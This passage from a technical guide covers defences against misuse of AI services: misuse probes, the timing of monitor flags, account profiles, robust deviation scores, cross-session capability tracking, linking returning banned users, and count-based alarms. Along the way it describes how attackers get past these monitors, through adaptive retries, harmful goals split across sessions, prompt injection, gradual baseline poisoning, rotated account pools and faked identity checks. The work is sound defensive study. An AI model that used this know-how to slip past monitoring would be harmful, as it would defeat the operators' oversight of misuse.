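Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe in place, the share of attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This result doesn't show what happens once attackers adapt, because the attacking program had never received feedback from the probe. A returning attacker who notices that certain conversations get cut off can keep trying until one doesn't. Even without that feedback, at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

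An operator can measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues did, by running the scorer silently for a week or more and then setting the threshold. Real misuse is normally too rare to affect the result much. The operator cannot measure recall from live traffic, so the best available estimate comes from incident examples held out of training.

### Flags that come too early or too late

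A scorer can flag a harmful conversation too early or too late. In Alfano and colleagues' test, the first alert came within the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful traces, earlier in 10% and later in 28%. The remaining 6% produced no alert.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), from the University of Oxford, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 traces of AI agents at work. In some traces, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and in others, the harmful instruction arrives by prompt injection. The configurations differed in what part of the conversation the monitor received and what it had to judge.

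Each harmful trace is assigned a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. In one trace, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would be too early because nothing harmful has happened yet, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft.

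The usual overall measure, the AUC (area under the curve), ignores this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC for whole traces doesn't depend on where the high score occurs, so a monitor that reacts at message 1 or 71 gets the same credit as one that reacts at message 25.

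Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the split-up attacks at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless traces. Their first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of the harmful traces, and in almost all the other attacks they caught, it came before the window. One monitor that received the whole conversation and judged the user's intent had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 96% of the attacks, but only 17% of its first flags were in the window.

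Instructing the same monitor to judge the agent's current action instead greatly increased the share in the window, to 43%, with hardly any loss in AUC. The change helped even more with prompt injection, where the user has done nothing wrong, raising the AUC from 0.52, little better than guessing, to 0.985.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the monitors. A single model wrote the agents' side of the conversations and the tool results. For the split-up attacks, language models also chose the message where each window opened, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 traces checked. When Pramod and colleagues accepted flags up to four messages early, the share in the window rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared, but the ranking stayed the same.

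If the operator cuts off a conversation after an early flag, customers doing harmless preparatory work may lose access, and a reviewer will find little evidence to justify the decision. If the operator only queues the conversation for review, the reviewer can read on and see where it leads. A late flag cannot prevent the harm, but the operator can still use it to find the attacker's account.

The monitors also flagged traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Even the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces on most models. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as false positives, which makes sense for a system that blocks conversations. During a watch period, however, a refused request for the known attack may be the first sign that the attacker is back, so the operator should record it as an attempt. If an attacker spreads the steps over several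 sessions, the monitors may not flag any single session, and the operator has to combine the evidence from the whole account.

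## Tracking each account's behaviour over time

Someone who asks for a login page on Monday and a password-reset email on Thursday may have done nothing suspicious on either day. To notice the combination, the operator needs to keep a profile of each account's activity and update it daily.

Banks and telephone companies have long tracked each account's behaviour to find fraud. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe systems that give every account a suspicion score, rank the accounts, and direct investigators to those whose scores are highest or have suddenly risen. Bolton and Hand stress that statistics can seldom prove fraud, so a high score is only a reason to look more closely.

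### From conversation scores to a profile

A simple profile has one row per account per day, which summarises the day's conversation scores in a few numbers. The highest score and the number of conversations above a threshold are better choices than the average, which can hide a few high scores among many low ones. Suppose an account has 200 conversations in a day, of which 197 score 0.02 for phishing and three score 0.70. The average is 0.03, the same as for an account whose conversations all score a harmless 0.03.

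The number of flagged conversations means little without the total number of conversations. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a customer with 200 conversations a day will average about two false flags a day. A customer with five conversations a day should get two or more in a day only about once in 1,000 days. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is not true for a security trainer, whose requests may all look a little like phishing.

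Microsoft uses both levels in its abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI, a service that runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Classifiers rate individual requests and answers, and a further stage considers how frequent and how severe the harmful content in a customer's traffic is. Microsoft also offers a dashboard to companies that build applications on the service. It lists an abuse score from 0 to 1 for each user whose identifier the application sends, along with the score's recent trend and the number and share of abusive requests. Its charts of blocked requests cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, so an operator looking for phishing would need its own scorer. Microsoft advises checking the results against other signals before slowing down or suspending a user.

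The rest of the profile comes from usage data.

| Feature | What to record | Possible sign of misuse | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Requests and conversations per day | A thief is using the account too | The customer launched a product |
| Timing | Active hours, gaps between requests | A new user in another time zone, or a script | A scheduled overnight job |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the service refuses | Someone is testing the safeguards | A new classifier is stricter |
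| Variants of refused requests | Number of near-duplicates | Someone is looking for a wording that works | The service wrongly refused a fair question |
| Models and tools | Which models, which tool calls | The account has started a new kind of work | The customer added a feature |
| Location | Country and network of each address | Somebody else has the key | Travel, or a move to another cloud company |

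Zhang and colleagues suggest some finer measurements. Someone whose account repeatedly approaches its usage limit without reaching it may be trying to avoid notice. Long runs of prompts that differ by only a word or two, or answers that closely resemble one another, may come from someone collecting the model's answers to train a copy. A phisher may show neither pattern, so the operator should choose measurements that suit its incident.

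An account's level of activity seems to be a poor guide to its risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scores the risk of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Each score is out of 100, with up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and evasion, 35 for what the model could contribute, and 30 for actual or potential harm. The number of attack techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (r = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 scored 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

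The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one compromised machine to others in the same network scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. A profile should therefore record what kind of work an account does as well as how much. But every account in the study was malicious, so an operator cannot use these figures to judge how well a feature separates attackers from customers.

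### Three baselines

An account's own past is a very sensitive baseline if the customer has steady habits. Bolton and Hand mention people who use one credit card only for petrol and another only at the supermarket, so a single purchase of the wrong kind stands out. Many API keys also have regular patterns of use. If a key has translated product descriptions for a year, a request to scan a network is strange even if thousands of other customers make such requests.

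This baseline doesn't help detect the attacker's 20 new accounts in the invented service, because they will never have a history of honest use to compare with. It can reveal a thief using someone else's account, though Bolton and Hand warn that this kind of fraud can go unnoticed for a long time on telephone networks, where the thief's calls are mixed with the owner's.

An account can also be compared with similar accounts. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, match each credit card account with a peer group of accounts that behave like it, and flag the account if it departs strongly from that group. Suppose that online shops double their use of the invented service in the week before Christmas. Each shop's use would look suspicious compared with its own past but normal compared with that of the other shops.

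A new account has no past behaviour to match on, but the operator can group new accounts by details given at sign-up, such as price plan and country, and compare their first weeks. Bolton and Hand observe that people tend to use their first credit card cautiously, and that immediate use of a new card in many different places is suspicious. A new AI account that sends 3,000 well-formed requests in its first hour might be worth checking for the same reason.

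Comparing accounts with their peers can fail badly after an incident. If one attacker runs many accounts from the same template, a program that groups accounts by behaviour may put them together, so none of them stands out from its group. To guard against this, the operator can include the 60 banned accounts when forming the groups and treat any group that contains several of them as suspicious. Honest customers who behave unusually are also a problem, because they may have no close peers.

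An operator can always compare an account with the whole service, even in the account's first hour. This baseline works for behaviour that is rare everywhere, such as sending forty variants of a refused request in a day, but it is too coarse for most other features. Sending 5,000 requests a day is normal for an online shop but extraordinary for a student. An operator with one limit for everybody would flag the shop every day and could overlook a student's account that went from 10 requests a day to 500.

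An operator can sensibly compare a new account's behaviour with that of other new accounts and the whole service, then add a comparison with the account's own past after two or three weeks. The operator should keep the other comparisons running, since an account's own past is the baseline its user can most easily manipulate.

### A deviation score based on the median

A deviation score measures how far today's figure is from the baseline, relative to the figure's usual variation. The familiar version subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (1993) explains that this works poorly on small samples because extreme values pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, which makes them look less extreme. In a sample of ten, no value can score above 2.85, so the popular rule of flagging scores above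 3 would never flag anything.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin replace the mean with the median, the middle value when the values are in order. They replace the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the values from their median:

score = 0.6745 × (today's value − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts the score on about the same scale as the standard z-score when the values follow a bell curve. The suggested rule is to flag scores above 3.5 or below −3.5.

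A customer of the invented service normally sends about 400 requests a day. A thief has been using the customer's API key for two days when the operator switches on the deviation score. The previous nine daily counts are 410, 395, 420, 400, 385, 430, 405, 900 and 950, and today's is 900.

The median of the nine earlier counts is 410. Their distances from 410, in order, are 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 490 and 540, so the MAD is 15. Today's score is 0.6745 × (900 − 410) / 15 = 22, far above 3.5. The thief's first two days raise the mean of the nine counts to 522 and their standard deviation to 229, so the familiar score would be only 1.6, too low to flag the third day.

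The median stops working when hostile days make up more than half of the baseline. In a nine-day baseline, this happens after five days of theft, and the thief's traffic then counts as normal. Bolton and Hand report a suggestion from work on telephone fraud to leave very suspicious scores out when updating a profile. For this customer, the operator would keep the 900s and the 950 out of the baseline until a reviewer had cleared them.

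A gradual rise is harder to detect. If an account increases its requests by 3% every day, its score against the last nine days settles at about 1.8. After two months, the account sends almost six times as many requests, but its score has never come near the threshold.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied the same weakness in detectors that compare each new point with the average of earlier ones. If the detector stores only a fixed number of points, the effort needed to shift the average grows in proportion to the size of the shift. If it keeps every point, the effort grows exponentially, but the detector adapts poorly to legitimate changes. The operator could keep both a recent baseline and an older one, such as the account's figures from three months ago. The sixfold rise is obvious against the older baseline, but legitimate growth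 in a successful customer's use is obvious too.

Kloft and Laskov also proved that this kind of manipulation becomes much harder if the attacker controls only a limited share of the data. That limit protects a baseline drawn from thousands of accounts, where 20 hostile ones have very little effect, but not an account's own baseline, because an attacker who owns the account supplies all of its history.

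The score is undefined if more than half the baseline days have the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This will often happen with refusals, since many customers have none for weeks. The operator can set a minimum for the MAD, or record the first refusal as something new. Offices are quiet at weekends, so it makes sense to compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks. Usage counts also tend to include a few very large values even when nothing is wrong, and taking logarithms of the counts before calculating the score reduces the resulting false alarms.

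Some false alarms will remain. In simulations by Iglewicz and Hoaglin with random values from a bell curve, a threshold of 3.5 would have flagged at least one value in 5% to 10% of samples. For 200,000 accounts, this could mean more than a thousand false alarms a day from a single feature. The operator can get more use from the score by using it to rank accounts that already match a rule on the watch list.

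### A customer's key in someone else's hands

The AI API key that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used for about three weeks is a good test of these methods, because thieves took over an honest customer's account. Besides breaking into the French retail chain, they probed an online identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit that they had already breached, according to Anthropic. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards, which was disguised as a French police website.

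The volume of requests might not have revealed any of this. Suppose the company normally sends 50,000 requests a day, with a MAD of 2,000, and the thieves add 500. The volume score rises by 0.6745 × 500 / 2,000, or about 0.17, which nobody would notice. But 300 tool calls for network scanning in a day would stand out if the same key had produced none in the previous three months. For a large customer, the most useful features are likely to be those that were at or near zero before the theft, such as requests involving a new tool, country or kind of task.

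An operator can make these changes easier to detect by giving each application its own key. If one key serves a company's translation tool, its coding assistant and its research team, almost any request will look normal. A key that serves only the translation tool has a much narrower baseline.

Credit card thieves typically spend as much as they can before the owner blocks the card, according to Bolton and Hand, so a sudden jump in spending often exposes them. The ShinyHunters affiliates had reason to be more patient, since they needed the key to keep working while they attacked one organisation after another. Over three weeks, a nine-day baseline that updated automatically would have fully incorporated their activity. Bolton and Hand recommend measuring how long each fraud runs before it is detected, as well as the share detected. Detection time matters for stolen keys too, because an operator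 may eventually find them all but too late.

The company may have had little chance to notice the theft, because the thieves took its keys from its software vendors. The AI provider could see the requests, while the company might have seen only a slightly larger bill. Once either notices, the remedy is to replace the key rather than ban the account, which would punish the victim. The operator should also remove the period of the theft from the account's baseline. If similar requests then appear under the new key, the thieves probably still have access to wherever the company or its vendors store it.

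### Adding up what an account has obtained

A deviation score can detect change, but an attacker who splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking tasks may never do anything unusual. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector for this case. It keeps a list of what the model has given users and ignores what they say they want.

Experts first divide each attack of concern into components, which Isak and Dressman call capabilities. For phishing, these might be a login form that captures passwords, a message template, hosting instructions and code for sending email. After each session, a language model processes the assistant's answers and classifies each capability on the list as provided or not provided. The result is a vector of ones and zeros.

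Magnet then combines the account's vectors with OR, so a capability counts as obtained if any session provided it. In this invented example, the account collects three of the four components in just over a week.

| Session | Login form | Message template | Hosting instructions | Email-sending code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
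| Next Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Account so far** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Magnet flags an account when it has obtained a set fraction of the parts of any attack. With a threshold of 75%, it would flag this account on the second Tuesday. The harmless session on Wednesday and the second login form don't change the fraction. A reviewer also gets a clear reason for the flag, which is that the account has obtained three of the four parts of a phishing attack.

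Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other, which they adapted from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), selected the 20 messages from the account's history that were most similar to descriptions of known attacks and judged those together. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
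|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1. Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all, which raises recall by at least 27 percentage points. Magnet leads the compressed history by three points. If half the scenarios were attacks, that difference is about five attacks, which is too few to establish that Magnet is better.

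Giving the judge the complete history is not an easy alternative. When Azarafrooz tested a model that read every message from every session in order, it missed about twice as many...

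## Recognising banned users who return under new accounts

A new account starts with an empty profile, so an attacker can escape a poor record by opening one. In the earlier phishing example, Magnet flagged an account that had obtained three of the four parts of an attack. If the attacker had obtained two parts through one account and two through another, each account would have stayed at 50%, below the threshold. An operator who knew that both accounts belonged to the same attacker could combine the parts and find the complete attack.

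### Traits that carry over to a new account

The operator links a new account to a banned one by comparing their payment details, devices, networks, sign-up details, timing and habits. A returning user may enter the same card number, or a new card with the same billing address. Virtual cards make this comparison less useful because they let one payer use a different number for every account. The operator can recognise a device by a cookie or by its combination of browser, screen and language settings, but a program that reaches the model through an API has no browser to examine. Network addresses are weaker evidence because many unrelated people use the same VPN or the same residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through ordinary households' internet connections.

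Shared patterns can reveal that one person or program opened several accounts. The email addresses may follow one format, or the accounts may all wait three days before their first request. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, someone opened an account with a randomly generated email address, and the account was soon used to produce a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Investigators traced the operator's logins to proxies shared with a banned "account farm". The account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators could therefore use the proxies to link the account to whoever ran the relay, but not to identify the customer who wanted the application.

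Accounts under common control may also act at the same time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts, attributed by the company to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, that sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods. Accounts it attributes to another developer, MiniMax, moved nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Honest customers also try new models quickly, so a switch like this is useful evidence only in combination with other traits.

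Banned users can return under new identities and continue the same project. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing it through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The work still had distinctive features, such as a software test that failed if certain biology prompts reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Anthropic doesn't explain how it recognised the operator, but searching for signs of an unfinished project seems promising. The platform's users were harder to follow because they reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, which left no stored text to compare.

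Some attackers prepare for such comparisons. In Anthropic's cases, the studio behind more than 20 deceptive dating apps varied the names in its code from app to app to defeat app stores' similarity checks.

### Multiplying the odds

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for deciding whether two records describe the same person. It gives each shared trait a likelihood ratio. For a banned attacker, this is the share of the attacker's new accounts that have the trait, divided by the share of all other accounts that have it. The operator starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of a link before looking at any traits, and multiplies them by the ratio for each match:

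odds of a link = prior odds × ratio for trait 1 × ratio for trait 2 × …

In the invented service, 20 of the 200,000 active accounts belong to the attacker, so the prior odds that any one account is the attacker's are about 1 to 10,000. A real operator would have to estimate these odds, and an estimate ten times too high would make the final odds ten times too high. The ratios below are also invented. The network exit is the point where a VPN's traffic joins the open internet.

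| Trait shared with the banned accounts | Attacker's new accounts | Other accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment card | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| Prompts that resemble the template | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Network exit | 10% | 2% | 5 |

For an account with all three traits, the odds of a link are 1/10,000 × 1,000 × 100 × 5 = 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the account is on a free trial and has no card to compare, the odds fall to 1/10,000 × 100 × 5 = 1/20, or 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. An account that pays with a new card has almost the same odds as one with no card, because 99% of the attacker's accounts use new cards.

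At these odds, about 20 harmless accounts and one of the attacker's would match on both the template and the exit. The reviewers can check all 21 in a few hours, but banning them automatically would be a serious mistake.

Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. They link pairs of records above the upper threshold, treat pairs below the lower one as unrelated, and have a person examine the rest. They proved that, for given error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to examine.

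The operator can use ordinary traffic to estimate how common a trait is among other accounts, because nearly all of that traffic is unrelated to the attacker. Estimating how often returning attackers keep a trait is much harder, because the only known examples are the ones the operator has caught. If it caught them because they reused a card, for example, card reuse will look more common among returning attackers than it is.

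### Why related traits inflate the odds

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the traits are independent, which is often false. Independence here means that having one trait does not make another more likely, either among the attacker's accounts or among all other accounts.

Suppose the operator adds a fourth trait, generating a company's login page. If 90% of the attacker's accounts do this and 1% of the others do, the ratio is 90. For the account without a card, the odds of a link were 1 to 20. Multiplying them by 90 gives 4.5 to 1 in favour, a probability of 82%.

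But suppose that half the harmless accounts that match the template also generate login pages for security training. The operator has then mostly counted the same evidence twice, because the ratio among accounts that match the template is only 90% / 50% = 1.8. The correct odds are about 1 to 11, a probability of 8%.

Device details can also match between different people. Two people who own the same popular laptop in the same country may share a browser version, screen size and time zone. The operator can count closely related traits as one piece of evidence, or measure how often the whole combination occurs in ordinary traffic.

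### Finding groups of accounts in a graph

A new account that shares no traits with any banned account may still be linked to one through another account. For example, it may use the same device as a second new account that pays with a banned account's card. To find such chains, the operator can build a graph in which each account is a point and each shared trait is a line between two points. Software then looks for clusters, which are groups of accounts with many strong connections to each other and few to the rest.

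Traits that many accounts share can make the graph useless. If 3,000 students use a university's internet address, that address alone creates about 4.5 million connections between accounts and may put an attacker in the same large cluster as the students. The operator can leave out traits that more than, say, 50 accounts share, and give rarer traits more weight. Requiring at least two independent connections before an account joins a cluster also helps, because long chains of single matches soon reach innocent people.

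The graph is particularly useful when an attacker spreads traffic thinly across many accounts. Anthropic reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, too few for any per-account limit to catch.

Repeated prompts can connect accounts that share no payment card or address. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst. The instruction is harmless by itself, but it became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow capability.

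Many of the new accounts belong to proxy services that resell access and replace each account that is banned. Anthropic calls their networks "hydra clusters" and found one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That network served both customers who were harvesting Claude's answers and unrelated customers, so a cluster of linked accounts may identify who supplies the accounts but not who is misusing them.

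### Alibaba and the second pool of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that operators affiliated with Alibaba had done it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and said the campaign was the largest of its kind it had measured. The operators wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, so they added to every request a fixed prompt that made Claude write it out.

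The operators used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the other pool. Anthropic does not say how long this took or how it recognised the traffic afterwards. The fixed prompt would have been a good clue, because it stays the same when the cards and addresses change.

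At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the roughly 3,500 accounts in use averaged about 850 each. Some accounts in the replacement pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an operator who assumed that every account in a pool served the same customer would have attributed three companies' requests to one.

In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies, published in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks one. A provider could use this switching to find the replacement accounts by banning a group all at once and looking for other accounts that become much busier within the hour. Many legitimate accounts also become busier in any given hour, so the timing has to be combined with other traits. The agencies also advise AI companies to watch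 for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare activity across providers, because these campaigns often use several.

Anthropic made the attribution to Alibaba itself and expresses high confidence in it, but has not published the underlying account records. The US agencies also accuse Alibaba of distilling American models in late 2025, though they may have relied partly on information from the AI companies.

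Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities in a letter dated 10 June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Those dates overlap with the period in the September report, so the totals cannot simply be added. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and The Edge Singapore reported that it had no comment.

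Others in China have disputed the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. In September, China's commerce ministry responded to the US agencies' advisory by calling their allegations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. This was not a reply from Alibaba to Anthropic.

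### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

A person with one spare account leaves far fewer traces than a pool of thousands of accounts. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack without telling the police.

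In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the shooter's first account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but found no credible and imminent planning, which was then its standard for contacting the police. The company also had a system to recognise people who opened new accounts after a ban for violent activities, but it did not discover the shooter's second account until the police had named the suspect. It then passed that account to the police.

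O'Leary does not say when the shooter opened the second account, how the shooter used it or why the system missed it. The shooter's name, or other details that became public with it, presumably helped OpenAI find the account. Names are hard to match automatically because many people share them and users can invent them. The Fellegi and Sunter method gives a match on a rare name much more weight than a match on a common one.

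OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible before it wrote the letter. O'Leary says the company would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. In the letter, OpenAI also commits to improving how it detects people who evade bans, with priority for the highest-risk offenders, and to periodically reviewing its thresholds for detecting violent activities.

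Two months later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) listed possible steps after a serious violation, including banning the user's other accounts and trying to detect and stop new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI does not say which of these steps it introduced after the shooting or how often they work, so it is hard to tell how much its detection of returning users has improved.

Prioritising accounts that may belong to dangerous banned users is sensible even when the evidence for a link is weak. A 5% chance that an account belongs to someone banned for planning violence may justify immediate review, while the same chance that it belongs to a banned phisher may justify a place in the ordinary review queue.

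### Links to the wrong people

At odds of 50 to 1, about one link in 51 is wrong. A large provider that banned 10,000 accounts at those odds would shut out nearly 200 innocent customers, even if it had calculated the odds correctly.

The formula may well have overestimated the odds that a new account belongs to a banned user, because innocent people close to that user often share several traits with them. Suppose an operator bans an employee of a marketing company for phishing. A colleague may pay with the same company card, use the same company VPN and copy prompts from the same shared folder. The formula gives the colleague the same odds of 50 to 1 as a returning attacker. Its ratios come from the whole customer base, where this combination of traits is extremely rare, but the combination is normal among colleagues.

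Families can share a card, a computer and a home connection, so a teenager's ban could lead to a parent being banned too. The sign-up date helps to separate such cases, because an account with two years of honest use is less suspicious than one opened the day after the ban, though an attacker can also keep old accounts in reserve. An account that shares a card with a banned one may also belong to a victim, since proxy services open accounts with stolen cards whose owners may be customers themselves.

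Privacy tools also lead to false links between accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used disposable email addresses and proxies, but a journalist protecting a source or someone hiding from a violent former partner might use them too. Because these tools have many unrelated users, a customer's use of one is very weak evidence of a connection with a particular attacker.

When the operator is unsure whether a new account belongs to a banned user, it can ask for proof of identity instead of banning the account. Anthropic can require this when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Honest customers can usually pass, but some have no suitable document or don't want to give one to an AI company. The operator also has to protect the documents it collects.

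Suppose 2% of the invented service's honest customers would fail or refuse an identity check. Checking all 200,000 accounts to look for the attacker's 20 would drive away about 4,000 honest customers. Checking only the 21 accounts that match on the template and the network exit would probably drive away none, but it would reach only one of the attacker's accounts.

Determined resellers can get past identity checks. According to Lawfare, intermediaries who sell American AI services to Chinese users produce fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification. The check then confirms the identity of someone other than the user. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, published in May 2026, which found resellers openly offering Claude for as little as a tenth of the official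 price. Resellers may fund that discount partly by using stolen cards and selling customers' conversations. Stricter checks still make each new account more expensive, and an attacker who needs thousands of accounts has to bear that cost again every time the operator bans a pool of them.

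## Setting statistical alarms on counts and rates

An attacker who passes an identity check and shares no card or device with a banned account still has to carry out the attack. If enough new accounts are used for attacks, the service's daily totals rise, even though each account looks ordinary. Totals also vary for harmless reasons, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is large or long enough to investigate.

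Suppose the invented service has trained a classifier on the incident's examples. The classifier matches 20 conversations on an average day, nearly all of them from real security trainers. The operator wants to detect whether the average rises to 30, which could happen if the attacker's 20 new accounts each used the phishing template every other day. In the first five days of the watch period, the classifier matches 22, 27, 31, 29 and 33 conversations. All five counts are above average, but none is extraordinary.

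### A fixed limit on the daily count

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces statistical alarms to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's rule raised an alarm as soon as one measurement fell outside fixed limits.

If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, their daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives the usual upper limit for such counts, three standard deviations above the mean:

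limit = mean + 3 × √mean

For a mean of 20, the limit is 33.4. The highest of the five counts is 33, so this rule raises no alarm.

Two figures describe how well an alarm works. The average run length is the average time to a false alarm, and the detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. For a fixed limit, Ontario Tech University's *statistical quality control tipsheet* gives the average run length as 1/p, where p is the chance that a count crosses the limit. A daily Poisson count with a mean of 20 reaches 34 on 0.27% of days, so an alarm set at 34 gives a false alarm about every 370 days on average.

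If the mean rises to 30, the count crosses the limit on about 26% of days, and the average delay is just under four days. The operator in the example was a little unlucky, since the probability of five days in a row without an alarm is 23%. An operator who wants fewer false alarms could wait for a count of 38, which puts them about 4,600 days apart, but the average delay for a rise to 30 then grows to 11 days. The rule uses only today's count, so a whole week of fairly high counts makes no difference.

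### A weighted average of recent days

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, takes earlier days into account. S. W. Roberts introduced it in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The formula in JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2026) amounts to:

today's average = w × today's count + (1 − w) × yesterday's average

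The average starts at the baseline, here 20. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and a smaller weight gives a smoother average that reacts more slowly. With w = 0.2, the average varies only a third as much as the daily counts, so a limit set at three of the average's standard deviations above the baseline is 24.5. The average passes this limit on the fourth day.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) detects small, lasting rises well and also gives the operator an estimate of the current level. It is less suited to catching a single very bad day, because a count of 40 after a quiet week moves the average only from 20 to 24.

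### Adding up the excess with CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. Each day the operator adds the count to a running sum and subtracts a reference value k. If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero:

today's sum = max(0, yesterday's sum + today's count − k)

Without the reset, a quiet month would build up a large negative balance, and an attack would have to cancel it before the sum could rise. For Poisson counts, Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard reference value, which they credit to Lucas:

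k = (raised mean − normal mean) / ln(raised mean / normal mean)

Here k is 10 / ln(1.5), or about 24.7, the count that is equally likely under a mean of 20 and a mean of 30. Counts above k are evidence for the higher mean and increase the sum, while counts below k reduce it. The operator raises an alarm when the sum passes 20, the threshold in this example.

| Day | Matches | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
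| 1 | 22 | 20.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 31 | 23.6 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 29 | 24.7 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 33 | 26.3 | 21.3 |
| **Alarm above** | **33.4** | **24.5** | **20** |

The CUSUM raises its alarm on day five, a day after the EWMA, but with these limits it raises far fewer false alarms. By a lower bound due to the statistician Gary Lorden, false alarms are on average at least 1.5^h days apart, where h is the threshold. For a threshold of 20, that is about 3,300 days, and the true average is several times longer.

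After a rise to 30, the sum grows by an average of 30 − 24.7 = 5.3 a day. The operator can use this growth rate to choose a threshold. The delays in the next table are approximate.

| Threshold | False alarms at least this far apart, on average | Average delay for a rise to 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|
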